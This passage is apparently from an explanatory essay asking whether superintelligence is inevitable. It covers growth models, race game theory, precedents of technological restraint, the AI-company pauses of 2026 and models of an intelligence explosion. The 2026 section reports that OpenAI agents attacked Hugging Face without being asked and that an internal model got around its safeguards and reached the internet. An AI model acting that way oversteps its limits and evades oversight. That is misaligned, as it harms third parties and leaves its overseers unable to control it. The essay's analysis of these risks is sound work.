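The Moon landings are different, because people had the capability and gave it up. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since. NASA received more than 4% of US federal spending at its peak in the mid-1960s, but once the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, few politicians wanted to keep paying.

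Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the conjecture, because people obtained the capability and Bostrom never said they would keep using it. But if Congress had cancelled the programme in 1965, landing a person on the Moon would still take far more than a tiny effort today, even after six decades of general progress in computers, materials and rockets. When a project's cost falls that slowly, a decision not to fund it can delay the result for generations.

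### "An" industrial revolution and "the" Industrial Revolution

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) simulates the world economy from 25,000 BC, when the world had about 3.3 million people. In the model, people have ideas, ideas raise output, higher output allows the population to grow, and a larger population has more ideas. The fixed supply of land counteracts this growth, because as the population rises there is less land per person.

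The core of the model is a formula for how many new ideas people produce in each period:

new ideas = δ × (number of researchers)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

Here δ is a constant that sets the overall rate. Jones sets λ at ¾, so doubling the number of researchers yields only about 1.7 times as many new ideas, because some researchers will have the same idea. He sets φ at ½, which means earlier discoveries help, and doubling the stock of ideas makes researchers about 1.4 times as productive.

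In the version Jones simulates, new ideas can overcome the shortage of land only if λ/(1 − φ) is greater than ⅓, which is land's share of production. With his values it is 1.5, well above the threshold. If everything else stayed the same, it would fall below the threshold only if φ were below −1.25, which would mean each doubling of the stock of ideas made researchers at least 58% less productive.

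In the first simulation, Jones lets a constant 0.5% of output go to inventors and adds no shocks. Living standards hardly change for thousands of years, then rise sharply at around the time of the real Industrial Revolution. This timing results partly from choosing suitable numbers, and the simulated population is too large throughout.

To match the historical population exactly, Jones then lets the inventors' share vary, which he interprets as better or worse property rights, and cuts productivity in periods such as the Black Death. In this version the share rises from 0.4% in the nineteenth century to an assumed 5% in the twentieth. The yearly number of new ideas grows about 110,000-fold between the start of the simulation and the twentieth century. He attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, 4 to earlier discoveries and 245 to the larger share for inventors.

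Finally, he removes the twentieth-century improvement by keeping the inventors' share at its nineteenth-century level forever. An industrial revolution still happens, but more than 300 years later. Jones concludes that some industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for the parameter values he uses, but that the one that made people rich in the twentieth century was not.

His result depends on much the same condition as Bostrom's conjecture. If the inventors' share is zero, nobody in the model has new ideas and no industrial revolution ever comes. In the version fitted to real population figures, the share is zero for about 1,600 of the 2,200 years between 500 BC and AD 1700, partly because Jones sets it to zero whenever the population grew too slowly for the model. Still, this gives some reason not to take for granted Bostrom's condition that "research does not effectively cease". Jones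 suggests that the rise and decline of property rights may explain why growth surged and later ended in places such as ancient Rome and China.

Other economists have also built their answers into their models. In some of the models Jones reviews, an industrial revolution is inevitable from the start, while in one by Robert Lucas it needs a push from outside. So the simulations can't settle whether the industrial revolution had to happen. Jones does show that even when an event is inevitable, its date can vary by three centuries depending on how a society treats its inventors.

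### Kurzweil's curve and Modis's ceiling

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) contrasts the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "strong" belief in a coming transformation with Bostrom's "weak" belief, which treats it as likely but not guaranteed. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially for a while and then levelling off. But he argues that a new technology then takes over with a steeper curve, so overall growth stays exponential. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns" and traces it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge.

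Bostrom objects that the trends Kurzweil cites may not last. He also objects that Kurzweil picks fast-moving fields such as computing, whereas the world economy, which reflects all useful technology, took about 20 years to double when Bostrom was writing. Finally, Bostrom argues that if progress had always been exponential, it should be vastly faster now than it was long ago, yet the historian of technology Vaclav Smil thinks the 1880s were the most innovative decade ever.

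Fisher and Severini describe a discouraging precedent. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The physicist Theodore Modis replies to Kurzweil that the overall curve is also an S-curve, and that we are mistaking its early part for an endless exponential. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate at level x is r × (1 − x/K), where r is the growth rate at the start and K is the ceiling. When x is 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than a pure exponential. If the ceiling were ten times higher, growth at the same level would be 0.1% slower. No real data are clean enough to distinguish these cases, so someone on the early part of the curve can't tell from the curve alone how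 high it will go.

Modis ran into this difficulty himself. He fitted an S-curve to internet use and got a ceiling near 72% of the population. In the United States and most other rich countries, more than 90% of people are now online. He was right that growth would level off, since internet use can't exceed 100%, but his ceiling was too low. Kurzweil could fairly argue that smartphones brought in people who had never wanted a computer, and that this is how a new curve takes over from an old one.

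So Modis is probably right that AI progress will flatten eventually, but the Singularity depends on whether it flattens below or above superintelligence, and we can't tell which from either man's curve. Bostrom's conjecture has the advantage here because it doesn't need a curve. A century of stagnation wouldn't refute it, provided that research later picked up again.

### One capability or one enormous project?

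The conjecture is most convincing for things that many people want and can reach in many ways, such as flight, and least convincing for a single huge project that somebody has to keep paying for, such as Apollo. How far it helps with superintelligence depends on which of these superintelligence is more like.

There seem to be several ways to reach superintelligence, and something would have to block all of them to keep it out of reach. Besides programming or training an AI, Bostrom describes *uploading*, in which scientists would scan a human brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run the result on a computer. Good enough scanners and computers could make up for a poor understanding of how the brain works, and vice versa. An upload would not be superintelligent at first, but people could copy it and run it faster.

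These routes aren't fully independent, however. They all need a great deal of computing power, so they would all become harder if chips stopped getting cheaper. The route that currently looks shortest does resemble Apollo, in that a few organisations with enormous budgets do most of the leading work.

AI research differs from Apollo in how it is funded. NASA had nothing to sell before it reached the Moon and little afterwards, so the programme depended on continued political support. AI companies can sell each improved system, and if one of them gives up, its competitors have a reason to continue. Much of the money also goes to computation, which people want for many other purposes, so they would keep making it cheaper even if nobody were trying to build superintelligence. This is Bostrom's second mechanism, and it applies much better to AI than to Moon rockets.

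On balance, superintelligence looks like a basic capability that people are currently pursuing through an Apollo-sized project. If the funding ran out, superintelligence would probably be delayed for a long time, as in Jones's last run. The remaining doubt is how difficult it is to reach. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't need much power. But we have no example of anything far above human level, so we have no proof that every step toward it is feasible.

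If superintelligent machines are feasible, general progress will keep reducing the effort needed to build them. A university department might be able to attempt in 50 years what only a giant company can attempt today, and a few determined hobbyists might manage it later. Anyone who wanted to prevent it would have to stop smaller and smaller groups.

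## Could people choose not to build it?

Vinge thought that no government could stop the groups working toward the Singularity, even while those groups were still large. In 1993 he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." His argument relied on competition rather than unlimited time. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he expected progress to continue even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. Banning such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

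Vinge's argument about competition was new in 1993. According to Fisher and Severini, he had declared the Singularity inevitable ten years earlier, but without any claim about how people compete. In 1993 he also applied the argument to safety, reasoning that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He thought people could still influence how the Singularity began but could not prevent it.

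The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the argument a general form in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe calls his mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Societies that adopt whatever makes them richer and stronger tend to conquer or outcompete the others, or the others copy them to survive. This doesn't require machines to want anything, so it avoids a common objection to determinism. He expects the mechanism to work best across many societies and long periods, since a single town or country can go its own way for quite a while.

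Japan once chose to hold back a technology, the gun. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had pacified the country by the early seventeenth century, restricted gunmaking, and Japanese firearms hardly improved for two hundred years. Then American warships entered Edo Bay in 1853, and twenty years later Japan was conscripting a modern army.

Competition undermines a ban only if some competitor ignores it. If every country had given up guns, nobody could have sailed to Japan with them and forced it to reconsider. The new technology must also make its adopters stronger, and a superintelligence that its makers could not control might not do that.

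### When racing pays

Suppose two rivals, which could be companies or countries, each choose between racing towards superintelligence and holding back. Neither can control what the other does. The payoffs are invented. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. But if either races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with −20. The table shows the average payoff to one of the rivals.

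| Chance of disaster | This rival's choice | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Hold back | 3 | −0.4 |
| 2% | Race | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 20% | Hold back | 3 | −4 |
| 20% | Race | 0 | −2.4 |

When the chance of disaster is 2%, each rival does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists say that racing *dominates*. Both therefore race and get 1.6, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge had in mind.

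When the chance of disaster is 20%, a side whose rival holds back gets 3 by holding back too and 0 by racing, so neither side has a reason to break an agreement to hold back. But if the rival is racing, holding back yields −4 and racing yields −2.4, because the disaster threatens both sides and the racer at least has a share of the prize. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. With these payoffs, the outcome in which both hold back is stable only when the chance of disaster is above 8%.

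Vinge claimed that progress would continue even if all governments were in deadly fear, but this is the weakest part of his argument. Frightened governments would want to hold back if they could trust each other to do the same. In the case with a 20% chance of disaster, one rival does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 35% likely to do the same. If a second racer would make everyone hurry and raise the chance of disaster from 20% to above 27%, holding back is better even when the other rival is already racing.

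Fear of disaster prevents a race only if both sides share it, however. If one side puts the chance of disaster at 2%, it will race regardless. The other side may put the chance at 20%, but it can predict that the first will race, so it will race as well. With ten companies instead of two, one confident optimist could be enough to start them all racing.

Katja Grace raised a similar objection in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). People who call AI an arms race often assume that the winner gets a prize. If the first superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, there is nothing to win, and a company that understood this would stop without a treaty.

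### Can believing in the race cause it?

In the 20% case, the outcome depends on what the rivals expect of each other. A company that is sure its competitors will race should race too, which confirms its competitors' expectation that it would. Fisher and Severini make this point about AGI, writing that if it does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is.

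Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, collected examples of this belief in a 2025 Guardian essay arguing that human-level AI is not inevitable. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer when he told the New York Times that "Technology happens because it is possible". The effective accelerationists, a Silicon Valley movement, argue that the second law of thermodynamics makes AGI inevitable. But that law also holds in places where no technology has developed, so it can't make AGI inevitable by itself. Lovely replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices, and that people can influence the forces behind those choices.

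In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) adds that we should consider who is claiming that AI is inevitable, since AI companies make money when people adopt it. He admits that the argument is persuasive in national security, where falling behind may put a country at risk, but he thinks it also leads governments to neglect arms control. As an example of a reversal, he cites smartphones, which people had come to regard as a fact of life until American school districts began banning them from classrooms.

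This example offers limited support because the schools only stopped children using phones, while phone companies went on making better ones. To prevent a Singularity, people would have to refuse to build the technology, or at least never switch it on.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mixes the two views. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described humanity as entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes another part of the essay, in which Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". These statements are consistent because he thinks the rite of passage is inevitable but its outcome is not. But if believing that doom is inevitable can help bring it about, so can believing that the rite of passage is inevitable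 help bring that about. According to thezvi, Amodei ends up saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless.

A self-fulfilling belief can still be true. If the chance of disaster really is 2% and the other payoffs are as above, both sides will race even if each expects the other to hold back. Changing what people believe about their rivals helps only if they already fear disaster enough to hold back when they expect their rivals to do the same.

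### Four precedents

Grace's essay lists many technologies that people have held back, including a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year. American regulators barred such vaccines in 1979 and kept the ban for more than 25 years, because an early trial seemed to have caused rheumatic fever. A technology can therefore go undeveloped for decades even if it would be very valuable.

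Four other cases come up most often in arguments about AI.

| Technology | Temptation | Rule | Known breach | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different species) | New medicines, such as insulin made by bacteria | Biologists' voluntary moratorium on the riskiest experiments, July 1974; US safety guidelines from 1976 | In 1977 a San Francisco team admitted using an uncertified piece of DNA in work on insulin | About seven months, then under rules that became looser |
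| Human reproductive cloning | Genetically related children for people who can't otherwise have them | Bans in dozens of countries after the cloning of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997 | No confirmed birth, though several people have claimed one | About 29 years |
| Heritable gene editing | Sparing children an inherited disease, and perhaps enhancing them | Bans in many countries; in 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead | He Jiankui edited embryos in China that became three children; a court sentenced him to three years in prison | About three years from the summit to the first births |
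| Biological weapons | Killing large numbers of people cheaply | A treaty banning possession, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme into the early 1990s | The ban on possession failed at once; no government has openly used such weapons since 1945 |

Cloning has the best record of restraint, but it also gives the least advantage over rivals. A country that allowed it would not gain a stronger army or economy, so Dafoe's mechanism hardly applies. Biological weapons are closer to AI in this respect, and the Soviet Union cheated on the ban on an industrial scale. Even this case may make restraint look easier than it would be for AI, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies when President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, so it lost little.

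Another difference is that the rules on gene editing and biological weapons have survived being broken. He Jiankui's experiment produced three children, but most scientists condemned it and kept to the rule. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, yet the treaty is still in force. If a single secret project started an intelligence explosion, there might be no chance to restore the rule. The relevant figure for the Singularity is therefore the time until the *first* breach. That was about three years for gene editing. The biological weapons treaty was breached from the day it came into force, because the Soviet programme was already running.

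We also can't learn much from the record about whether restraint will last. If the chance that somebody clones a baby were 10% a year, there would still be almost a 5% chance of getting through 29 years without one, so we can't comfortably rule out a yearly chance just below 10%. For a Singularity to stay improbable for 10,000 years, its chance would have to average about one in 95,000 a year, as we saw earlier. Nobody has watched any ban for long enough to show that it is this reliable.

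The recombinant DNA moratorium was meant to be temporary. The biologists stopped because they did not yet know how dangerous the experiments were, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Most of the research then went ahead. By 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by bacteria. This is a good precedent for pausing AI research until people know how to do it safely, but not for giving it up.

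A permanent refusal would affect whether the Singularity happens, while a delay would mainly affect when. If everyone stopped for two years and then carried on as before, the Singularity would come two years later, and the chance of it ever happening would stay almost the same. That chance would change much only if people used the two years to make later restraint easier, for example by working out how to inspect each other's computers.

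### What a permanent refusal would take

Bostrom thinks a permanent refusal would have to bind everyone, last for tens of thousands of years and not itself transform the human condition. Enough people would first have to become unwilling to continue, even though research now looks unstoppable.

Bostrom allows that institutions or attitudes could block further development without anyone intending it. In some society, liability, licensing and general dislike of AI might make the research so unattractive that nobody pursues it, even without a law against superintelligence. Such a society would still have to meet the other conditions, since one country with different habits could build superintelligence anyway.

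He is asking what could keep humanity from becoming posthuman by any route, which is a much broader question than what could prevent a Singularity. People could reject self-improving AI and still pursue medicine, spaceflight and even most AI. Some opponents of AGI propose roughly this. They would ban systems that are autonomous, general and smarter than people, but keep building powerful tools that don't have all three traits.

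People would agree to that much more readily, because nobody would have to give up a cancer cure. But the ban would be harder to enforce, because as the permitted tools improved, a group that wanted to break it would have less left to do. It might only need to connect a very good planning tool to a very good programming tool and let them run.

Fear of accidents has led some rich countries to give up nuclear power despite its value, but it hasn't stopped other countries from building reactors. After the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power and their government closed the country's reactors. Germany shut its last ones in 2023, while China was building dozens.

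### Are data centres easier to police?

If governments agreed to limit large AI training runs, the limit would be easier to monitor than the ban on biological weapons. A biological weapons plant needs much the same equipment as a vaccine factory, and the 1972 treaty has no inspectors. Training a leading AI model currently takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, and governments could look for both. They could also monitor the chip supply, because only a few companies can make the chips, and all of them depend on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the most advanced machines used to print them.

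Chips also matter to Vinge's claim that a ban just changes who gets there first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from spying or smuggled chips. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of this help.

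The article considers two ways to slow down. Limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate AI research, would shrink their lead over Chinese companies but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead kept building models but waited longer to release them, the true gap would probably stay the same or widen, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

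Losing chips also matters less than one might think, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each new generation of models took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its chips would fall behind by only about 30% of a generation.

These estimates are good news for a country that wants to slow down without an agreement, but they don't show that it could safely stop. If it stopped, its rivals would eventually pass it, even though they would progress more slowly without its work to draw on.

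Chip controls also get weaker as researchers learn to do the same work with less computation. If better methods halved the number of chips needed every year, a model that took 100,000 chips today would take about 3,100 in five years and about 100 in ten. This rate is invented, and a ban on large training runs would slow it, because researchers need some large runs to test which methods work. Inspectors could easily find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but they could miss 100 chips in an office. AI's large chip and power needs therefore make it unusually easy to restrain for now, perhaps for a decade or two. To make the restraint permanent, governments would also have to stop people from improving the methods, and much of that work needs only a few clever people and some computers.

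### The pauses of 2026

Until recently, arguments about whether AI companies could slow down had almost no evidence to go on. In 2026 some of them tried it.

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Vinge would have predicted that such a promise would lapse when competitors were close.

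In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI delayed training again in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

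That month Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up AI research, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. By "pacing" he meant that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders would check. He explicitly did not mean halting.

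Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His case for slowing down is the same as the one for the Asilomar pause, that researchers should stop long enough to learn something and then continue.

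His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Then companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply fully endorsed the plan.

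The evaluators matter because a company is more likely to hold back if it can check that its rivals are doing so too. The treaty on biological weapons never had an equivalent. But the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, competition is making it harder for evaluators to provide that check.

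Governments also took cautious steps in September. Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. Neither agreement sets a limit on how capable an AI system can be.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. No incident had forced the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents it as one of several first steps towards rules he would like to see in law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 further employees to safety and related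 work, and will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. Smaller research projects are continuing during the delay.

This is better evidence for choice than the OpenAI pauses, since nothing had just gone wrong. But rivals still determine what counts as a long delay. Six weeks is short by the standards of the biologists of 1974. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

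Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which had started trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But one morning's price is weak evidence, and shareholders might feel differently about a two-year delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step, and he proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading Amodei's new essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

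The arithmetic supports him on the voluntary wait. Häggström supposes there might be six more generations of Claude once full recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because Anthropic can keep using the previous model for research while it waits. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, about as much extra time as Amodei says would help.

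Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first is about racing. The other two would count against a pause even if every country joined it, and someone who accepts them would say the payoff table undervalues building AI. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, the obstacle is his own preference rather than what his rivals might do.

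Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could still build superintelligence within those limits, though the proposal sounds closer to refusal than anything in Amodei's essay. It also praises commercial competition and says that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Those are the two pressures in Dafoe's mechanism, and any limit would have to withstand both.

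The events of 2026 support only a weaker version of Vinge's argument. Companies that expected danger did slow down, and Lotz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge the competitive disadvantage of doing so. But the pauses with a stated length lasted weeks, and no leading company has offered to give up superintelligence permanently.

Amodei wants laws because he doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. A law could give each American company good reason to expect its American rivals to hold back, and that expectation is what makes restraint stable in the 20% case. It would not bind Chinese companies, so for them Amodei is counting on export controls and his third step, which so far consists of a hotline and an agreement to keep talking.

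## Does progress keep accelerating once AI can do AI research?

I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines than people can, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But his argument shows only that each machine could design a better one. It doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be or how long the work would take. If the research ran out of improvements before it produced anything dangerous, nobody would need to restrain self-improving AI.

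Suppose the first superhuman machine is 10% more intelligent than the people who designed it. The machine it designs is 5% more intelligent than that, the next is another 2.5% more intelligent, and so on forever, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

### What Chalmers added to Good

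Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, mentions this pattern of shrinking gains as one way an intelligence explosion could fail. Chalmers is a philosopher who is broadly on Good's side, and he splits the argument into three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+.
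3. Soon after AI+, there will be superintelligence, by which he means a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon after" means within decades.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. If they simulate a brain, making the simulation more accurate would not make it cleverer, so that method might not lead beyond human level. But if the AI comes from a learning algorithm, as today's leading systems do, engineers can probably improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

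The third premise comes from Good, and Chalmers points out that it needs an extra assumption. Under this assumption, which he calls the *proportionality thesis*, an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

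Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. The machines might also decide that building a more intelligent successor was against their own interests. Chalmers thinks motives of this kind are the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen. So he claims only that the ability to bring about the Singularity would be enough if nothing interfered, not that the Singularity is inevitable.

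This qualification can set aside serious obstacles. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. If it counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be true even if a lack of chips were bound to stall AI progress. Forecasters have to consider the supply of chips however the shortage is classified.

### Harder ideas and bigger research teams

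Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines could become about as intelligent as people, but disputes that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion requires growth to stay extremely fast while intelligence increases many times over, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. A famous 1960 model of population growth extended the trend of the time and predicted an infinite number of people in 2026, but the actual number is a little over 8 billion.

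Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He says that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

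Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Even computer chips follow this pattern. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law, but only because research effort rose 18-fold. Having AI do the research would not solve the problem, because the easy ideas would already be gone.

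He uses the same figures to argue against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This result depends partly on Bostrom's assumption that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, but the effort put into chips, at least, was far from constant.

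But the history of chips also shows that ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an explosion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of the transistor count. If better chips had supplied the research effort themselves, and nothing else had limited progress, it would have accelerated.

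Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in performance. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength.

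The argument from Elo ratings is weaker than it looks because, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by the philosopher Toby Ord explains, Elo is a logarithmic scale. A program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so those odds grow exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so someone could describe the same progress as linear or exponential. A better way to find out whether the loop accelerates is to ask how much research a better AI can do and how much research the next improvement takes.

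### Two papers, then six, then eighteen

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare these two quantities using an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, improve the software enough to double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress then slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

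Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling is quicker than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if each takes more than twice as much.

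Eth and Davidson express this as the *returns to research*, r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For software to double once, cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. Meanwhile the number of AI researchers has doubled, so they do research twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives

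length of a doubling = length of the previous doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

At r = 1 the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes that AI does all the research, that the chips stay the same, that twice as many researchers do twice as much work, and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | All later doublings finish |
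|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 256 years | 512 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 28.5 months | 12 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3 years | After 55 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 20 months | After 20.5 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. The 55 months is the sum of the infinite series 6 + 5.3 + 4.8 + …, in which each number is 0.89 times the one before. Nobody expects infinitely efficient software after 55 months, so something the model leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

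Software could still improve quickly if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a leading AI model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years perhaps millions. The first AI systems able to do all AI research might therefore immediately cut the time software efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, and software would become about 30 times as efficient within a year. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems now improve at roughly this rate from better software and more and better chips combined.

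### Is r above 1?

The best-known estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which compared the efficiency of image-recognition software with the number of researchers in the field. Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling takes six months, a value of 2.4 would mean an explosion that is over in a year and a half, while at 0.8 the tenth doubling alone would take more than two years.

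Epoch's central estimates of r for other kinds of software vary just as much: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently systems that learn by trial and error use data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. None of these estimates is for AI that does research. Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware, or about 5 for recent graphics chips, though he and Eth say these figures may be too high. The estimate for graphics chips is close to the rough figure of 5 we get from Thorstad's own example.

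Eth and Davidson first raise the software estimates to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because measures of training efficiency leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the past improvements came while researchers were getting more computing power every year. They conclude that an explosion on fixed chips is "at least decently likely" if people don't prevent it. Both adjustments are judgements, and each is about as large as the difference between an estimate that implies an explosion and one that implies a fizzle.

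Later work has not removed the uncertainty. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models, and again they fall on both sides of 1. It also explains how poor the data are on both research effort and the improvements it produces. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, both it and Eth and Davidson's paper rely heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, so similar numbers in the two papers should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

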